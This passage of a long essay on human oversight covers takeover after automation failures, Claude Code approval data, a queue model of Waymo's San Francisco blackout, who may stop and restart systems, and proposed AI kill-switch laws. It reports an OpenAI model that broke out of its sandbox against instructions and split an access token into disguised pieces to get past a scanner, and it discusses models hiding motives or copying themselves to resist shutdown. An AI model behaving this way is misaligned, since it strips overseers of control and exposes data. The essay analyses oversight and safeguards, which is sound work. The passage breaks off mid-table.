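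Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. If that is right, these users are not becoming complacent in the way Bainbridge feared. They have an advantage over the operator in Tempe, because programming with an agent gives them something to read and decide every few minutes. But the figures don't measure how often users should have interrupted and didn't. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or a correction, and some users stopped the agent only because it was slow.

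Interrupting an agent is also much easier than replacing it. A programmer who stops Claude Code usually tells it to try something else. An operator who has just lost confidence in the agent can't do that, and the interruption figures don't show whether she could finish the work without it.

The same data suggest that oversight can rely less on human vigilance if agents ask for help when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Asking brings people in while they still have time to understand the problem, though the refund agent would not have asked.

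### Practice, rehearsal and gradual handover

Bainbridge's suggested remedy was for operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, to practise on a simulator. If each of the retailer's three clerks handles ten refunds a week without the agent, at four minutes each, the practice takes only two hours of staff time a week in total. The clerks should also decide the claims and look for the errors, since the pilots in the 747 simulator had kept their manual skills better than their mental ones. The case for regular manual work rests mainly on evidence that skills fade, which doesn't establish that ten refunds a week is enough to maintain them.

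Rehearsal has more direct support. Besides the one-second improvement between first and second takeovers in the simulators, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues concluded from tests on real roads that drivers need repeated exposure before they can resume control with ease (*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*). But people can learn a drill without learning to handle the same emergency when it surprises them. In a 2013 simulator study, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots the same emergencies they practised in training, but at unexpected moments. The pilots' responses became slower and much less consistent. The crew of Flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed readings, but only in a different phase of flight.

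The retailer should therefore hold rehearsals without notice and vary the fault. One month a manager might plant wrong account numbers in a test copy of the database, and the next she might make the agent unavailable during a busy morning. She can record how long the clerks take to reach 45 refunds an hour by hand and how many errors they make before then. She can check those results against a target such as "45 an hour within 30 minutes", but not against a policy that staff will "switch to manual".

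Gradual handover gives the operator time to understand the situation before she has to take control. A car can announce a motorway exit a minute ahead and keep driving until the driver is ready. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers who could anticipate the request took over about half a second faster, although few experiments tested this. Bainbridge's plant operators gained the same time by arriving early.

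A gradual handover works only if something trustworthy stays in control in the meantime. The refund agent's payments are faulty, so the retailer has to stop them at once, even if the clerks don't feel ready to take over. It also has to hold the queue, so that no more faulty payments go out while the clerks take over one channel at a time and catch up. The agent can keep answering customers during the handover.

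### When nobody can take over in time

Some systems have to reach a safe state without human help. This is clearest when harm comes before a person could respond, as in the last second before the Tempe crash or the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. Practice doesn't change this much. It saved the simulator drivers about a second, which matters when they have seven seconds to take over but hardly helps when they have only one.

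Takeover is also unrealistic when there may be no one able to respond. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or a child. The operator of an agent that runs overnight may be asleep. A remote operator may be busy with another vehicle when a takeover request arrives.

Sometimes people have the time to take over but no longer have any means of doing the work. Shelby describes a financial firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm then discards the rules, it can't monitor payments without AI, and appointing someone to take over won't change that. He suggests that the firm maintain a set of rules to fall back on. In an emergency, software applies those rules, and people decide afterwards which of the payments it held should go through.

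## When requests for help outnumber the operators

Even a trained, alert operator can't take over in time if hundreds of systems need help at once. One person can supervise many machines only because each rarely needs help. This arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights and driverless taxis stood at them waiting for operators to respond to their requests for help.

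### The San Francisco power failure

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may go. The car waits for the answer, and the assistant advises but doesn't steer.

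According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation spiked, the backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some of them because its own buildings had lost power. From about 5 pm, requests for help far exceeded their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

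Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself. Some cars stopped more than once, so the stops involved fewer cars than the more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis described by the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA (2026). The count also includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

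Where the cars stopped matters more than how many stopped. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The power failure had overloaded the hotline as well as the remote assistants, so the city's way of reporting blocked roads failed at the same time as the cars.

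In the first days after the outage, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. According to Waymo, however, requests for help came in faster than operators answered them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests may have made the backlog worse. Outsiders can't check this. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it runs per remote operator.

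Waymo had been equally reluctant to share information with the state. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January the company withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later and argued that the commission didn't need new rules to address the event. Neither the commission nor the California DMV seems to have published findings on the outage itself.

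### How the queue settles

A small change in each car can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a company runs 800 cars and employs ten operators, each of whom answers one request a minute. A car that sends a request stands still until an operator answers.

Let N be the number of cars, c the number of requests the operators can answer per minute, and T the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. If M cars are moving, they send M/T requests a minute.

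On a normal day, each moving car sends a request once every two hours, so T is 120. Even when all 800 cars are moving, they send 6.7 requests a minute, and the operators can answer ten.

In a blackout each moving car sends a request once in ten minutes. At first, 800 moving cars send 80 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 70 cars every minute. But a waiting car sends no further requests, so the flow shrinks as cars stop. It levels off when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the operators can answer:

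M / T = c, so M = cT = 10 × 10 = 100

The other 700 cars are waiting. The operators handle ten cars a minute, so a car that joins the back of the queue waits 700/10, or 70 minutes. In general, the wait is N/c − T. As a check, each car drives for ten minutes and waits for 70, so it sends one request every 80 minutes, and 800 cars together send ten requests a minute.

The fleet reaches this state quickly. The number of cars still moving after t minutes is 100 + 700e^(−t/10), so half the fleet has stopped within nine minutes and 665 cars have stopped within half an hour. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

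The backlog takes longer to clear than it took to form. When the power returns, cars go back to making one request every two hours, but the ten operators still have 700 cars to answer, and new requests keep arriving. The operators need about two hours to catch up, unless the software withdraws requests that no longer need an answer.

Hiring more operators helps, but it takes a lot of them.

| Operators | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Typical wait |
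|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 80 | Nearly all | Few | About a minute |

Waymo has not released staffing or waiting times for the San Francisco outage, so these figures do not reconstruct it. The model also leaves out stopped cars blocking one another, which Smith noticed robotaxis doing in pictures of the outage. A blocked car may also need help, which would lower T further and leave even fewer cars moving.

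### Why average staffing fails

In this invented example, the fleet normally sends about 400 requests an hour, and the operators can answer 600. That margin is ample if the cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van on one street and a burst pipe on another. Chance then typically moves the hourly total by about 20 either way, so the fleet would practically never send 600 requests. A larger fleet's load would be even more predictable, because more of the cars' good and bad luck would cancel out.

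A blackout removes this protection because it raises every car's need for help at the same time. Each added car then increases the surge in requests instead of helping to even out the load. This danger barely shows in yearly averages. If the invented fleet has one six-hour blackout a year, its average demand rises only from 6.67 requests a minute to 6.72, so a manager who staffs for the average would see no reason to hire more operators.

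The cause can also lie inside the company. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Baidu initially gave no public explanation, but Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". If the cars had lost contact with the company, more remote operators would not have got them moving. Passengers still had to wait for human help. According to ForkLog (2026), one told a journalist that she needed half an hour to reach customer service, and some were stuck in their cars for more than an hour.

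A single fault or change can also make many software agents need help at once. If the retailer's three refund agents read one faulty database, all three need checking on the same morning. If a company has 800 agents built on one model, an update could make all of them ask for permission more often.

### Approvals that become automatic

An agent that needs a person's approval for each action can overload its operator in the same way, but the overload is harder to see. When remote assistants fall behind, cars are left standing in the street, whereas an approver can catch up by reading less. If the ten hypothetical operators spent 7.5 seconds on each request instead of a minute, they could answer 80 a minute and clear the queue, but they wouldn't really be checking the junctions.

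Data from the programming agent Claude Code provide some evidence that approvers do this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were harmless.

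In a more informative experiment, described in the later article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier than the rest from the start. But even if the real refusal rate were three times the 13.6% measured, people would still approve most dangerous commands.

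The refund clerk in propose-only mode gets 120 approval requests an hour, so she would pass her fiftieth after 25 minutes. If she then caught errors as rarely as the testers did late in their sessions, she would approve more than eleven of the twelve wrong refunds each hour. If she slowed down to check each refund properly, the backlog would keep growing, because customers, unlike waiting cars, keep sending new requests.

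Putting a tired person behind the automated check would add little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. In the earlier article, Anthropic also reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and warns that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Such review is only realistic if the reviewer gets few enough requests to stay careful.

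### Remedies and what they risk

Operators can reduce the load, reorder it, or add people to handle it. The middle column applies each remedy to the invented blackout.

| Remedy | Effect on the fleet of 800 | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One decision for many similar requests | If it settles nine in ten, requests fall from 80 a minute to 8 and ten operators cope | One wrong answer reaches every car |
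| Most harmful cases first | If one request in 20 is urgent, those cars wait about a minute and the others about 74 | A dangerous car with a low rank waits even longer |
| Fewer cars on the road | With 100 cars out, hardly any has to wait | People lose transport, perhaps in an emergency |
| A safe default when no answer comes | Cars clear the junction by themselves | Hundreds of cars make the same unchecked manoeuvre |
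| Reserve operators | With 80 on duty, nearly all the cars keep moving | Reserves arrive late or out of practice |

Grouped decisions suit a blackout because most of the requests need the same decision. People may also give a larger decision more thought. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, though some may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger. The grouping has to use reliable information. If the retailer used its faulty database to sort refunds into batches, the clerk would approve the wrong ones in bulk.

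Ranking requests by harm changes which cars wait longest, but not how many get answered. In the table, urgent cars wait about 69 minutes less and all the others wait four minutes more. Waymo told the city in March that it had created a kind of triage system. But a car's software may not detect that it is holding up an ambulance. The ambulance crew knows, so a report from them should move that car to the front of the queue, and somebody has to answer their call. The order also matters where cars block one another, since freeing the right one may release several behind it.

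In the invented blackout, taking cars off the road early would lose the fleet almost no service, because only 100 cars are moving anyway. The other 700 would stand in depots and parking spaces instead of junctions. Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm on 18 November 2026, but at least five cars still got stuck in flooded San Francisco streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo withdrew the service altogether before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

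Power failures can seldom be forecast, so the trigger for withdrawing cars has to be the request rate. Waymo says in its filing that it now has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. In the invented fleet, about 275 cars would already be waiting if an alert led to a withdrawal within five minutes, compared with 665 after half an hour.

Governments can also limit fleets permanently. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. ArenaEV's *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* reports that China temporarily stopped issuing new licences after the Wuhan stoppage, so no company could add cars. A cap on cars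 alone wouldn't prevent a backlog, because a company could cut its operators in the same proportion. The permit would have to limit the number of cars based on how many requests the company's staff can answer in a blackout.

Acting on a default when no answer comes ends the wait but doesn't resolve the uncertainty that led to the request. A car that pulls over to reach a minimal risk condition needs a free space at the kerb, and 700 cars won't all find one in the same few streets. For the refund agent, refusing is usually safe enough, as is pausing when nobody responds to an alert. Claude Code's automated check blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. The person then reviews the difficult cases without first having to approve hundreds of easy ones.

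Reserve staff have to be available almost immediately. In the invented example, if 70 extra operators join the original ten after half an hour, 665 cars are already waiting, and about 245 are still waiting ten minutes later. Reserve staff also need to work somewhere unaffected by whatever stopped the cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. They may know the streets less well, but a power failure in San Francisco doesn't cut their power.

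### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars send fewer requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told the city hearing that in a region-wide outage the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

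There is a good case for fewer confirmation requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. Since more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on, many of the answers presumably just told the car to go ahead. Each needless request delayed the cars that did need a person. In the invented fleet, ten operators could just about keep up if cars sent one request every 80 minutes instead of every ten. Operators can also make mistakes. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that federal accident investigators described a remote operator who wrongly told a car to pass a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

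One objection to the update is that Waymo's cars sent those requests because the software was uncertain, and removing the requests doesn't necessarily make the software right. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A person had confirmed some of them, and Waymo doesn't say how many. Even if all of them had been unassisted and none had caused a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as one in about 2,300 crossings, or three collisions in another outage of the same size. Waymo also says police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could drive against an officer's signal.

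Waymo's cars have made that kind of mistake elsewhere. In November 2026 the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways after three drove into a closed construction site and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo said the construction-site incidents caused no injuries or collisions. These incidents show that the software can carry on when it ought to stop, though not that the cars mishandle dark junctions. An instruction sent to a whole fleet also creates a new shared cause of failure. If it is wrong, every car in the region makes the same mistake, and no remote assistant is looking at any of them.

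For an ordinary dark junction, Waymo's choice is probably better, because the long waits did known harm and the cars have at least some record of handling four-way stops. The choice is harder to defend at a junction with a police officer, an emergency vehicle or a fallen cable. Such junctions are far fewer, so the company could keep human confirmation there and still have operators free to give it.

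## Who may stop the system and who may restart it

A robotaxi company can let its cars decide whether to cross a dark junction, but a person has to decide whether they should be on the road at all. Several people may be involved in such a decision. In the refund case, the clerk sees the fault. The head of customer service manages the staff who will have to pay refunds by hand if the agent is stopped. An engineer in another building has the login needed to block the agent's payments. Unless the retailer has already decided who may order the block, the clerk has to persuade both of them while the wrong payments cost £480 an hour.

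All three have reasons to hesitate. The clerk may fear blame for a needless stop. The head of customer service will have to answer for the queue if the system stops, but the money lost if it keeps running comes out of the finance department's budget. The engineer could stop the system in a minute but can't tell whether two complaints indicate a fault.

### One person's order or several people's agreement

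The retailer could let any clerk stop the agent, or require more than one to agree. Suppose each of its three clerks has a 60% chance of noticing a real fault, and suspects one on 2% of the days when nothing is wrong. If they judge independently, the choice of rule greatly affects how often they stop the agent, both for real faults and for false alarms.

| Who has to call for the stop | Real faults stopped | Days with a needless stop |
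|---|---|---|
| Any one clerk | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Any two | 64.8% | 0.12% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0008% |

If any clerk may stop the agent, the retailer has a needless stop about once every 17 days, which does little harm. If two clerks have to agree, needless stops almost disappear, but more than a third of the real faults continue. Clerks who look at the same screen will tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual differences between the two rules would be smaller.

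Approval from a manager adds delay as well. If the clerk takes 40 minutes to reach her, the retailer loses another £320.

Requiring approval for a stop makes more sense when stopping the system does serious harm, as in a hospital that uses an AI agent to order insulin. Even there, an operator can be allowed to impose a limited, reversible restriction immediately while someone with a wider view decides whether to go further. The approver needs a deputy and a deadline, after which the stop goes ahead without approval. The operator's authority also means little if she is blamed for a needless stop.

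### Why restarting needs more evidence

The same calculation governs stopping and restarting. Suppose propose-only mode costs the retailer £60 an hour in extra staff time. If p is the probability that the agent is faulty, letting it pay refunds for an hour costs £480p on average, so the restriction is cheaper when

p > 60/480 = 1/8

A clerk who has just compared two complaints might see a one-in-three chance of a fault, which is more than enough to justify stopping the agent. Before restarting it, the retailer, which already knows there was a fault, must see at least a seven-in-eight chance that the fault is gone.

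Suppose an engineer corrects the account numbers, and the retailer gives the repair an even chance of having worked. If the repair failed, one draft in ten will still contain a wrong account number. A failed repair would produce n correct drafts in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, so after n correct drafts the probability that the fault remains is

0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

This falls below one in eight after 19 correct drafts, which the agent can produce in under ten minutes. If the same fault cost £48,000 an hour, the retailer would need 64 correct drafts. In either case, the drafts have to include ones for customers whose records the database change affected, because drafts for other customers would have been correct anyway.

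A repair may also leave the cause in place, as happened when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026 after fixing only the known weaknesses. The retailer should therefore also be able to explain why the fault occurred, account for every payment pending when the system stopped, and confirm that the stop control still works.

The head of customer service shouldn't judge this evidence and approve the restart alone, because she wants her staff back. Suppose she and the engineer would each overlook a remaining fault one time in five, independently of each other. A faulty agent would then return to work 36% of the time if either of them could restart it alone, and 4% of the time if both had to agree.

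Under the American lockout standard for hazardous machinery, a worker who repairs a machine locks off its power with a padlock. Normally only she may remove the lock, so a production manager can't simply turn the machine back on. If she has left, her employer may have the lock removed only under a procedure that includes checking that she is off the premises and telling her before she resumes work.

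The retailer could divide authority like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold all refunds | Any clerk | A reasonable suspicion |
| Shut down the agent in every channel | The duty manager, or the clerk after ten minutes without a reply | Signs that holding refunds isn't enough |
| Restore small refunds in one channel | The engineer and the finance manager together | A known cause, correct drafts and a tested stop control |
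| Restore full powers | The same two people | A period of small refunds without errors |
| Restrict the agent again | Any clerk | A reasonable suspicion |

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped and restarted a model that a small number of its staff had been using. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped trying when they met a barrier in their *sandbox*, the closed environment in which they run, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

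In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Contest entrants are instructed to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its method there.

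OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Pausing the model could not make the method secret again. The leak seems to have done little harm, but customers' medical records would have been just as hard to take back.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. The model told its user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

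OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught neither kind of behaviour, and the company paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if they think the alarm is false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

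After a replay of earlier cases, the company restored limited access. On 20 July it reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It said the first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative and that it was still tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

The new arrangement splits the authority to restart between the company, which decides whether anyone may use the model, and the user, who decides whether a paused session continues. Letting the user decide may be reasonable after a false alarm about a harmless command. But she wants the result, so if the monitor has detected the model hiding a credential, somebody with no stake in the task should decide. Somebody independent should also review how the monitor is tuned, because the users who complain about interruptions benefit from a less sensitive monitor.

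OpenAI is the only source for most of this. It published no rates for missed or false alarms and no criteria that the model had to meet before access was restored. It did not say who approved the return or name any outside body that had checked it. It reported no serious circumvention, but this covers only what it had observed, and its observation had just failed elsewhere in the company. Its responders did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until the day it published the account. The account does show that a developer was willing to withdraw a useful model from its own staff and disclose the reasons.

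### What European law requires

Governments have begun to set rules for who must be able to stop an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires providers to design *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to monitor the system, notice anomalies, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

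Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as well as possible. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Together, Articles 14 and 15 require monitoring and a safe stop but leave restricted operation optional. Providers must check that their systems comply before selling them, but neither article requires regular tests of the stop control afterwards or sets conditions for a restart.

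Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who needs three signatures to press the stop button would probably lack that authority. The refund agent probably falls outside all three articles, because paying refunds isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

The duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate, such as machinery.

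### The bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the federal government order an AI system stopped. Its draft text covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

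For milder measures, the draft would only require the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the detailed rules, to consider making companies able to slow a model, disable one of its capabilities, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

An order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
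2. She orders the company to act in proportion to the incident.
3. The company preserves the model and its operating data, notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. Her department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic check.

The company has 48 hours to ask her to reconsider. She has five days to answer, and if she doesn't, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

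An audit after an order shows whether the company stopped that model on that day, but the draft requires no earlier test of whether it could. The draft also has no procedure for lifting an order, so a company that repairs its model on the tenth day, after the deadline for reconsideration, has to rely on the Secretary's goodwill or the court.

The list of covered incidents includes any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody suffers harm, but it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in in support of the bill. That attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the law didn't cover it. The government could have replied that a test stops being one when the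 agents attack another company. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why it doesn't address such a case.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide when to shut down their models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, and that Senator Rand Paul objected. The objection prevented passage by unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. Kennedy said every advanced model sold in the United States would need a shutdown switch. He did not mention a restricted mode, monitoring, or tests of the switch.

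### California's order and recommendations

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his order of 18 September 2026 as a change of position after public alarm about AI agents that had escaped their tests. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, Newsom uses the order to ask experts whether the law should require a shutdown switch and whether independent bodies should keep checking that it works. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) doesn't itself require any company to install one.

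Their report appeared in November and covers much more than an off switch. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a news report in Arabic, describes containment plans that developers would draw up with the cloud companies hosting their models. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

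Under California's proposal, the developer would have to act first. The state could order a stop if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). An order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would lift the order when the imminent danger had passed and then investigate.

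That condition for lifting an order needs careful wording, because a model that has been off for an hour poses no imminent danger, whatever is wrong with it. It is more useful to ask what the model would do if it ran again, and answering that requires the kind of evidence the retailer gathers before a restart.

Independent tests also require testers who don't depend on the AI companies. California doesn't have to publish its criteria for approving testers until May 2027. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR describes auditors as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The experts suggest that state officials could assign the evaluations, so that a company no longer chooses who tests its stop control.

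The recommendations have no legal force. Saxena reports that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and he wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

| Measure | Latest step | Restricted operation | Monitoring | Proof that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | In force, with these duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Optional | Required | Assessment before sale |
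| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Required for accounts and patterns of use, otherwise only considered | Incident reports, but no general duty to monitor | Audit after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast passage blocked on 16 September 2026 | None in Kennedy's description | None in Kennedy's description | None in Kennedy's description |
| California's recommendations | Bill drafted by late November 2026 | The least restrictive measure that suffices | Continuing outside assessment | Regular independent tests |

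### Should a government hold the stop?

Under both the federal and California proposals, officials could order a shutdown, and the company's staff would carry it out. Officials would have no switch of their own, so there would be no single government control for an attacker to seize. However, the order would work only if the company had a working control of its own.

The argument for such a power is that a developer has reason to wait for more evidence of danger than the public would want before withdrawing its main product. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who never bought it. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut one down. A legal duty would make them build the control before they need it.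 Another supporter expects customers to prefer developers who can stop their agents, but if that were certain, developers would probably build the control without a law.

Paul objected that Congress would be imposing an open-ended duty on a technology it doesn't understand. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill resolve much of this concern for small developers, but they don't help a hospital whose prescription software runs on a large company's model.

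Governments are also poorly placed to act quickly. The House bill would have given OpenAI 15 days to report the Hugging Face attack after learning that its agents had taken part, so the report would have been due by 4 August. California's recommendations would shorten the limit to 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe, but even a report within 24 hours, on 21 July, would have come eight days after the attack ended. A government's order is more useful against a developer that knows about a danger and refuses to act.

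An order to stop the system may also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might hide its motives, disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledge that it is hard to stop a model already running on outside servers. These risks are a reason to test the control against a model that resists. The control is still useful, because most faults, like the one in the refund database, involve no resistance.

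Officials can misuse the power too. A government could threaten a company it dislikes with a shutdown, or avoid stopping one it favours. The House bill requires a report to Congress on every order, and both proposals provide for court review. These safeguards are better at deterring abuse than at undoing the harm, since a week without its main product could ruin a company even if it later wins in court.

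A sudden stop also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Suppose the retailer's agent is working properly, but the developer of its underlying model has just received an order to stop the model. The agent stops, and with only three clerks the queue grows by 75 refunds an hour, or 600 in an eight-hour day. If the order stands for the seven days that reconsideration can take, 4,200 customers will be waiting. Every other business that uses the model will need extra staff in the same week, so temp agencies will run short of workers.

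The House bill would require the developer to notify the retailer, but only after the order. A narrower order would often do less damage. If only the model's ability to run code is dangerous, the developer can disable that ability and let the model keep drafting replies. The retailer can also protect itself by testing a second supplier's model in advance, and by agreeing with its bank and clerks which refunds to pay first when neither model is available.

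## Testing whether a fallback mode preserves oversight

The retailer can test its stop control with a penny payment, but that check doesn't involve the clerk, so it can't show whether she would notice, understand and correct a fault in propose-only mode. To find out, the retailer has to measure how its clerks perform in the fallback mode. They should do at least as well as in normal operation and correct faults before the harm becomes permanent.

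Neither standard is enough alone. If clerks catch 20% of faults in both modes, the fallback has preserved oversight that was already poor. If they catch 95% in normal operation and 80% in the fallback mode, they meet a target of 75%, but oversight gets worse just when the retailer has most reason to expect a fault.

### Five measures

Each of the usual measures can look good for a bad reason, so testers need several together.

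| Measure | In a test of the refund clerks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted faults that a clerk reports | A clerk who reports everything scores 100% |
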